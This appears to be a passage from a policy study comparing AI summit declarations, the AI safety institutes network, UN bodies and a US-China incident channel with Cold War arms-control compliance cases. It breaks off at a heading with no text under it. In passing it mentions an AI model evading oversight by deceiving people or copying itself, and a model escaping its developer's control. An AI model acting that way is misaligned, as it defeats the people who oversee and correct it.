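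### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models through misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They said developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing and evaluation. The governments promised much less themselves. They would study the risks together, develop policies that might differ by country, and meet again in 2024.

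The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced more specific texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces all of them. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer ministerial statement. The United States signed both. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join its agreements (MLex, 2024).

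The ministers described two severe risks: a model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, with the "ambition" of preparing proposals before the next summit, in France. This promise was weak, but it had a subject and a date, so outsiders could check whether proposals followed.

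### The American refusal in Paris

France held that summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the final statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain did not sign.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could stifle the AI industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little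 practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. Britain wanted a more demanding text, so a revision that satisfied it would probably have made the United States even less willing to sign.

The statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the resulting voluntary commitments, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". The statement contains nothing about frontier models, catastrophic harm or the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose by then.

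### The American signature in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to eNCA (2026). The United States signed the declaration anyway. It also signed a separate statement with India favoring an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

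Eighty-seven countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the final text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "evaluation". Its section on secure and trusted AI recognizes the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, once in the Paris statement and not at all in the Bletchley text.

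| Summit | United States | Safety | Risk | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | The main subject | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Safety testing and evaluations of frontier models |
| Seoul, 2024 | Signed | One of three goals, with innovation and inclusivity | Thresholds for severe risk | Outside evaluations and shared testing guidelines |
| Paris, 2025 | Declined | One short paragraph | Information integrity | Not mentioned |
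| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Not mentioned; "security" instead | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; shared benchmarks on a voluntary platform |

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the American signature as a bad sign. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), she argued that it showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The text is better evidence for her view than the signature is, because a government could sign it and change nothing. By the standard of depth, rejoining the forum therefore required almost nothing of the United States.

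### Concession or changed priorities

The hosts may have removed the safety language to win US support, or they may have lost interest in it themselves. Dated drafts help distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence suggests that France had its own reasons for the weak safety language in the Paris summit statement and was not trying to win over the United States. The Council of the EU's draft of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, already contains the final safety paragraph word for word. The Trump administration had then been in office for eighteen days. It would have been odd for France to weaken that paragraph for Washington's sake while keeping the passages on inclusivity, gender equality and sustainability that reportedly put the Americans off. France also had a reason to shift attention away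 from safety, since President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investment. According to CSIS, he announced more than €109 billion of it.

The New Delhi summit's response is harder to judge. The Council of the EU's copy of the draft *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, differs from the final text only in spelling, grammar and the list of signatories. India's government said it delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures, but it evidently made no substantive last-minute changes to win them, so any concession to Washington came before 10 February.

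India had good reasons of its own to prefer a text about access and growth. Nidhi Singh of the Carnegie Endowment (Singh, 2026) credits the summit with establishing that cooperation can legitimately be organized around the spread of AI and its benefits for development, even before safety questions are settled. Other governments seem to share that preference. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A host that listened only to governments might well have dropped the safety language without any American pressure.

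But India also dropped references to gender equality, linguistic diversity, and support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI. All of these were in the statement from the Paris summit, which India had co-chaired. The New Delhi declaration also adds a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty". The omissions closely match American objections, and a developing country had little obvious reason to make them for its own sake. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, at the summit, according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). India therefore probably did accommodate Washington, although more clearly on the UN and diversity than on safety. Earlier drafts could show whether Washington asked for the changes or India anticipated its objections.

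### Refusing a commitment and breaking one

Open refusal and breach both count as defection here, but they leave the other members in different positions. When the United States declined to sign the Paris statement, its position was public and it broke no promise in that statement, so the others had no breach to establish. A government that signs and then secretly does the opposite is harder to deal with, because the others must first discover the breach and then agree on what happened.

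The United States has kept at least part of what it signed at Seoul, despite its conduct in Paris and its refusal of new international commitments on AI. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to evaluate their models before release. This is roughly the outside evaluation that ministers had said they would promote.

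The thresholds fared worse. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union had aimed to develop proposals for them, but none of the later summit texts mentions that aim. The United States shares responsibility for this lapse with every other signatory, including France, which hosted the meeting meant to consider the proposals. Members can easily drop a promise they all share equally, because none is in a good position to accuse another.

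### The safety institutes change their name

The Seoul summit also led to a technical body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to its mission statement (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024), ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its members are government offices that test AI systems or help others test them, and they use the network to compare methods.

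In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex noted that the new name omitted "safety" (*International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

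The same two explanations apply here. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a network with "safety" in its name would have been awkward for Washington. But Britain had also renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, days after the Paris summit, so the network may simply have followed two of its most prominent members in dropping the word.

The United States was still a member when the network changed its name, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The network has since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in evaluation, as the AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The members gave up a word in the name but kept both the technical work and the American institute, which makes this the best case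 in the AI forums for a conciliatory approach. However, the work was never very demanding, since no member had to stop doing anything or accept another country's verdict on a model.

The network has no authority over developers, so what it learns about American models depends on what companies give to national institutes. Even the American government relies largely on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing and gives only a consultative role to the agency that houses the testing center. It is unclear whether the center will receive any models this way, let alone share its findings abroad.

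### The United Nations goes ahead

American opposition had almost no effect at the UN. On 12 February 2026, a week before the New Delhi summit, the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative called the panel and the associated dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

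The UN General Assembly's response differed from the summits' partly because of procedure. The Assembly decides by majority, so it can outvote the United States without changing the text, whereas a summit host needs signatures, and journalists will ask first about the most powerful country that withheld one. The lopsided vote is also some evidence that other governments don't simply copy a US refusal, since Washington objected as publicly as it could and hardly any government followed. Ukraine abstained for a different reason, its reservations about the expert Russia had nominated.

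The American boycott was also incomplete. All 193 member states were invited to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke there for the United States. She emphasized adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Washington had called the meeting illegitimate five months earlier, but it evidently preferred to have its view heard there.

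The UN could ignore the American objection partly because it was asking for so little. The panel synthesizes and analyzes existing research, so it depends on what developers and testers have already made available. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also declined to recommend policies in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. American companies can speak at the dialogue, but it has no power to make them answer questions, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The summits got an American signature after changing their texts, and the UN got an American speaker without changing its plans, but neither obtained a promise about any American model.

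### China's rival organization

China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations and is also building its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, which tentatively has its headquarters in that city.

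Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. A plan that China's economic planning agency released at the conference covers eight areas, one of which is security governance. Its focus is closer to that of the New Delhi summit than to that of Bletchley. The organization has no power over American developers, and its announced purpose does not include checking Chinese ones. It could still make absence more harmful to the United States if its members came to favor Chinese technology and standards.

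The United States has responded by forming groups of its own. At the second Pax Silica summit, in June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, and Pax Silica itself grew to 24 signatories. The United States is willing to sign multilateral texts on AI when it sets the agenda. Each of the two leading states now promises access and investment to a group of partners, and neither group asks its leader for restraint.

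### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made their most specific promises about AI incidents to each other. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also made clear that he would not slow American development or open it up to China, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

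By mid-November, the emergency mechanism was not yet operating. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use talks around the APEC meeting in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. The reported agreement set no date for the channel to open, so the two-month delay did not breach it. But if either side had suffered a serious incident that autumn, it would have had no settled procedure for telling the other.

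Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account was more general. Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough and said Washington had not yet published its own summary (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Without a shared text, it would be hard to say later what either side had promised.

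### Whether two rivals keep promises better

There is a good case for preferring this channel to a forum of 87 countries. The two states have about 90 percent of the computing power in the UN panel's figures, so they can deal with most of the danger between them. Each has intelligence services that watch the other, so it has some chance of detecting a breach on its own, and each can retaliate without asking permission. In a large forum, every member can hope that another will confront the offender, but in this channel only the other state can do it.

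Trade between the United States and China shows how an agreement can hold without an international body to enforce it. China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs. The two sides reached a truce that October and later extended it to 10 January 2027. Each had felt the effects of the other's measures and had something to lose if the truce ended.

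The repeated game described earlier gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to answer every discovered breach. Suppose the other side discovers half of all breaches. If it answers only half of those it discovers, an ordinary member complies when it values the next round at least 80 percent as much as the present one. If it answers all of them, that threshold falls to 67 percent. For a member that does nearly as well without the agreement, the threshold falls only from 94 to 89 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, but in this example a credible threat may not be enough to hold a state that thinks it hardly needs the deal.

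Trump put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to share anything. China can pressure the United States by threatening to cut off rare earths, but a threat that large is poorly suited to punishing a late or incomplete report about an AI accident. Incidents are also easier to hide than tariffs. If a model escapes its developer's control inside a laboratory and does no visible damage, the other government may never find out. A government that gives an honest report reveals a weakness to its main rival, so each side has a reason to disclose only part of what happened.

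The disputes that give the two states power over each other can also shut down the channel between them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while both men were in power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* were less confident, partly because Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress. A large forum is slower and weaker, but it usually survives when one leader leaves office.

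The United States and China have a strong common interest in one narrow promise, to warn each other quickly when an AI incident could be mistaken for an attack. Neither gains from an accidental war, and giving a warning is a small burden compared with pausing development. They could keep such a promise even if relations were quite hostile. A promise to slow down would require far better means of checking compliance, and the United States has refused to make such a promise. As of late November, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their tariff truce runs out.

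## The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and the unratified SALT II limits

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, a working version of the private channel that Washington and Beijing are still trying to set up. Its job was to help implement two agreements made that year. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against nuclear missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both were legally binding, but neither prescribed a penalty for violations. The commission consisted of one delegation from each country and had no power to decide who was right, so it could settle a question only if both governments were willing.

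### Complaints behind closed doors

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains testimony from Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, who had both led the American delegation. On the American side, a complaint began when intelligence agencies noticed something odd. An interagency group compared it with the text of the agreement and made a recommendation, and the president decided whether to raise it. If he did, the American commissioner put the question to his Soviet counterpart in Geneva, where the commission met at least twice a year. Graybeal judged from the replies that sensitive questions went up to the Politburo.

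The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim thought this privacy explained much of the commission's success. Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but they reacted badly to the same charge in public.

The Americans first raised compliance questions at a special session in early 1975. Their most serious concern was that the radar of the SA-5, an air-defense missile, seemed to have tracked ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty banned such tests because a country might otherwise turn its air defenses into a missile shield. Soviet officials denied conducting any forbidden test and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars to be used as instruments on a test range. The activity stopped soon afterward.

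The Soviets complained that the shelters American crews put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them were meant to hide the silos from Soviet satellites. From 1973 the shelters covered about 2,700 square feet. The United States said they protected the work from the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977 and, when the Soviets still objected, stopped using them in 1979. In both disputes, a government changed its conduct while insisting that it had been in the right, which would have been harder after a public accusation.

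Moscow did admit one breach. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) reports that the commission's first priority was to write procedures for dismantling surplus weapons. The Soviet Union could add missile submarines beyond a certain number only if it scrapped older launchers within four months of a new submarine starting sea trials. By early 1976, it was late in scrapping 41 launchers. Soviet officials acknowledged this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and accepted an American demand that no more such submarines start sea trials until then. The State Department later reported that the Soviets had met both conditions.

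The Soviets still had not met every dismantling requirement that autumn. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* counted 67 launchers due to be dismantled or destroyed by early October 1976. At least 39 met every requirement, and work on another 20 was essentially complete apart from leftover equipment. The State Department considered such discrepancies minor because nobody could fire a missile from the sites or quickly restore them.

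These cases support the managerial account, but neither side had to give up much in any of them. The Soviets would have needed far more testing to make the SA-5 useful against missiles, and American crews evidently managed without their shelters. The commission did less well when a dispute was over something valuable. In 1972 the United States wanted to limit the size of "light" missiles, failed to get Soviet agreement on a definition, and announced its own. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which was well over the American limit, and the commission could only leave the matter to the negotiators of the next treaty. Graybeal told the senators that one-sided declarations did not bind Moscow and that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention.

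### Seven years under an unratified treaty

That next treaty was SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Carter asked the Senate not to act on it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later Ronald Reagan still agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. SALT II therefore became a non-binding promise with unusually precise terms.

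| What SALT II limited | Limit for each side | Position in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | Washington accused Moscow of exceeding the permitted number |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | The United States exceeded it in November |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead ballistic missiles | 1,200 | The Soviet Union was a few launchers below |
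| Land-based launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 820 | The Soviet Union was a few launchers below |
| New types of land-based long-range missile | 1 | Washington accused Moscow of deploying a second |

Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, complained that the limits had allowed a large buildup. In 1979 the Soviet Union had about 600 land-based launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, against a limit of 820, and about 750 such launchers on land and at sea, against a limit of 1,200. The treaty therefore barely constrained Moscow at first. By 1986, however, Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of both limits without passing them. Stopping just short of two separate limits looks more like restraint, although the forces may simply have reached the size that Soviet planners wanted. To stay within the limits, Moscow had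 to withdraw old launchers as it added new ones.

The United States made room for new weapons by scrapping submarines that carried Poseidon missiles. It dismantled the Sam Rayburn in 1985, and in May 1986 Reagan ordered the retirement of two more. He said those two were not worth the cost of refueling. If that was his reason, their retirement is poor evidence that the promise constrained him.

By then Reagan had decided to stop observing the limits. A Pentagon paper attached to the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* gives the fullest list of alleged Soviet breaches. Besides the excess launchers and the second new missile, the SS-25, the paper alleges that the Soviets encrypted the data that missiles transmit during test flights and concealed which missiles belonged with which launchers. It also cites an unspecified problem with the payload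 of a submarine missile. In his reports to Congress, Reagan also accused Moscow of breaking other agreements, including the ban on biological weapons.

The encryption dispute arose from the treaty's wording, which prohibited a side from withholding test data only when this impeded verification. This time the Americans had wanted the ambiguity. Graybeal had praised such general language in 1979 because it would make Soviet conduct easier to challenge without revealing which data the Americans needed. By 1986 the US government was complaining that the Soviets encrypted almost everything. Although the wording made it easy to accuse them, it also made a violation hard to prove.

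The United States broke the 1,320 limit on 28 November 1986, when it finished converting its 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles. The limit covered both these bombers and launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, so with 130 bombers the United States could keep 1,190 launchers, and it had to give up one launcher for each additional bomber. Scrapping one more Poseidon submarine would have kept it under the limit for a while. Two were due for overhaul, and Poindexter's memorandum describes them as identical to the two that Reagan had retired in May to save money. Reagan's advisers unanimously recommended keeping them.

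Concern about appearances affected only when the White House broke the limit, and delayed the breach by a few weeks at most. An earlier *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* said that breaking the limit just before the November congressional elections would make it a partisan issue, and that waiting would do no significant military harm. The administration then acted before NATO ministers met in December.

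Reagan presented the decision as an answer to Soviet cheating, so it was both a defection and a punishment. It was a badly designed punishment because it removed limits that also held back the Soviet Union, which was still building missiles quickly. The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that Moscow was in a much better position to exploit a lapse. Republican senator John Chafee said the administration had "just handed (Moscow) an excuse" to resume a missile race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. Reagan tried to reduce this risk by promising not to deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviets did. There is no sign that the decision corrected any of the breaches he had cited.

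### A radar facing the wrong way

In 1983, American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, a building thirty stories high in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles, but it is exposed and poorly placed to direct a defense of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced northeast across Soviet territory. American officials feared that it was part of a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty prohibited.

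Later that year, the United States accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation, according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). Moscow replied that the radar tracked spacecraft. The defense was clever because the treaty exempted radars built for that purpose, and Washington had mentioned space tracking when the Soviets questioned a radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, in the 1970s. But the explanation was false, and Soviet officials knew it. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna faced the wrong way and that the radar contradicted the treaty.

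The Americans raised the matter in the commission and through senior diplomats, and Reagan complained about Soviet compliance to Mikhail Gorbachev in person, at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which Reagan signed in early 1987, notes that the Soviets had taken no corrective action. The Soviets let American legislators visit the site in 1987 but did not change their explanation of the radar.

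Moscow did begin to consider what it could get in return for concessions on the radar. A Soviet options paper, also published by George Washington University, suggested a moratorium on work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans took similar measures at their radars in Britain. As a "measure of last resort", Moscow could dismantle the equipment if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the ABM Treaty. That would have hampered Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop missile defenses. Moscow made nearly the same offer publicly in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

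The United States refused to make concessions in return for the Soviets correcting a breach. At a review of the ABM Treaty that August, it said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets tore down the radar. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). The Soviets stopped construction in October and proposed turning the site into an international space research center.

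The new George H. W. Bush administration insisted on demolition. In September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. That month, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was an early-warning station and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. Demolition began the following spring to try to clear the way for a treaty on strategic arms, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

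### Why Moscow gave way

Patient consultation explains little of this. The rule was clear, the Soviet Union could easily have stopped building, and at least some of its officials understood by 1986 that it was in breach. Five years of talks produced a false explanation and some offers to trade. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports Shevardnadze's claim that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", but Katayev's note makes it hard to believe that establishing the facts took that long.

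Supporters of quiet diplomacy can reply that Washington hardly tried it. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public allegations of cheating made useful discussion harder. Buchheim had predicted this. Still, the stakes were different from those of the 1970s, when Moscow could switch off the SA-5 radar without admitting anything. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a thirty-story building that Moscow could not remove quietly.

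Gorbachev's change of policy clearly mattered. In the speech that admitted the breach, Shevardnadze also condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, and it is hard to imagine an earlier Soviet foreign minister doing either. But a new attitude toward the West was not enough to stop construction of the radar, which continued for three and a half years after Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

American linkage of further agreements to the radar fits the timing better. In December 1987, Reagan signed a treaty with Gorbachev on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing, so until then Moscow could get agreements without giving it up. Work on the radar stopped within two months of the American statement that there would be no more agreements. The enforcement account predicts this sequence.

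The match is imperfect because Moscow had offered to dismantle the radar a month before that statement. But the offer came with a demanding condition, which Moscow dropped only after more than a year of American refusals. The most likely explanation combines linkage with Gorbachev's own goals. He wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, so Washington could withhold something he valued. The same threat would have mattered much less to a leader who was content with the arms race.

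American unity also helped. Paul Warnke, who had negotiated for Carter, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty, publicly said that the radar was a violation. Both were prominent supporters of arms control, so Moscow could not dismiss them as looking for an excuse to leave the treaty. The commission could not issue a finding of non-compliance, but Warnke and Smith's agreement with Reagan partly substituted for one.

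### The missile that Russia kept

The same methods later had the opposite result under the INF Treaty of December 1987. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and created another consultative body, the Special Verification Commission. From 2013 the United States told Russia privately that it suspected a breach, and in July 2014 it made the accusation public.

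Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of deploying forbidden launchers of its own. Graybeal had noticed Soviet officials doing the same in the 1970s, when they raised weak complaints to offset American ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the commission met in November 2016 and made no progress. It met again a year later. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until Washington published its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then claimed that the missile's range was below the limit.

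In December 2018, the United States gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty. At talks in Geneva in January, it insisted that Russia dismantle the disputed missile. Russia instead showed foreign observers a launcher and a missile container, but SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, says it is unclear whether either held the disputed missile. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

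Russia could keep up its denials longer than the Soviet Union had because the evidence against it was weaker. A satellite photograph showed which way the Krasnoyarsk antenna faced. But a missile's range depends on its fuel and design, and the INF Treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001. Still, all the NATO allies came to agree that the 9M729 was a violation, so weak evidence was only part of the problem.

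The larger difference was in what each government stood to lose. Moscow had threatened to leave the INF Treaty as early as 2007, and *The INF Treaty* (2019) describes growing Russian frustration with a ban that applied to the two former superpowers' missiles worldwide. It blames the treaty's rigidity and recommends more flexible ways to review terms and settle disputes. These might have helped if Russia had wanted to keep a revised treaty. But the main American threat was to end a restriction that Russia already disliked, and Washington was not withholding any agreement that Moscow wanted as much as Gorbachev had wanted a strategic arms treaty. Once the United States had withdrawn, Russia could deploy the 9M729 without violating the treaty.

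## Incomplete declarations of Russian biological and Syrian chemical weapons

The Soviet government denied for six years that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty. The new Russian government was more open about biological weapons. In 1992 it admitted that the Soviet Union had run an illegal program, but it never gave a full account, and Britain and the United States eventually stopped pressing for one. Syria declared and gave up a large chemical arsenal in 2013 but kept some of its weapons. In both cases, other governments soon had reason to think the declaration was incomplete. The Syrian government fell in December 2024, so inspectors can now compare what it declared with what it had, which nobody has been able to do in Russia.

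### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It is legally binding but has no inspectors. Members are supposed to send the United Nations a declaration each year, and since 1991 this has included a form on past weapons programs. The declarations are political promises that nobody verifies, like the reports AI companies file with the OECD.

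The lack of inspections may have made Soviet conduct worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the program by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed some of its former scientists. They conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. The United States had ended its offensive program in 1969.

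In 1979 a weapons factory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores and caused an outbreak. Other countries did not coordinate a response, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspection visits. British and American intelligence collected more evidence during the 1980s, but senior politicians paid little attention until Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet research director, defected to Britain in late 1989.

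Pasechnik had worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that Moscow created in 1973 as a cover for weapons work. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, by 1987 Biopreparat could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited a British and American team to visit Biopreparat sites.

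In April 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive program and issued an edict to dismantle it. Russia also filled in the United Nations form on past programs. The form covered only research and development since 1946, so a country could complete it without revealing how much it had produced or how well its weapons worked. Britain and the United States were evidently not satisfied with Russia's answers, because Russia agreed that September to clarify them.

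### Visits to the civilian sites

That agreement was part of a joint statement Russia, Britain and the United States issued on 14 September 1992. Like the yearly declarations, it was a political commitment. Russia stated that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test facilities. It agreed to let British and American teams visit any non-military biological site at any time, provided commercial secrets were protected, and Russian teams would make visits in return. The three governments still had to negotiate access to military laboratories.

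Kelly describes what the British and American visitors encountered, both on the first tour in January 1991 and after the joint statement.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Obolensk | Officials cited quarantine rules to keep visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing germ aerosols |
| January 1991 | Koltsovo | Technical staff admitted to smallpox research, and senior officials contradicted them |
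| January 1991 | Leningrad | Officials said that contained milling machines were for grinding salt |
| November 1992 | St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad) | A Russian commission left the questions to foreign observers and concluded that nothing improper was going on |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk | Visitors saw evidence of past weapons work, such as hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines |

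Long negotiations over access before the first tour gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Kantajan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who took part in the tour on the Soviet side, later defected too and confirmed that officials had deceived the visitors.

On the later visits, the British and Americans could see only four sites in a round, and the Russians counted each organization as a separate site. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the weapons plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organizations, so a team that wanted to see one of those as well had to give up a visit somewhere else.

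Reciprocity also distracted from the purpose of the visits. Gorbachev's original invitation had asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to make visits of their own. Soviet inspectors toured derelict American plants in December 1991 and claimed to have found a mothballed capability. In 1994 a Russian team inspected two Pfizer drug plants, and the company let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened.

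At a meeting in London in April 1994, Britain and the United States gave Russia a confidential account of their own former weapons programs. Russia did not reciprocate, and the presentation it gave in Moscow that October fell well short of what the other two expected. The three sides met for the last time a year later. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who never answered. By then, no British or American team had entered a Russian military biological laboratory.

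### Why Britain and the United States did not press harder

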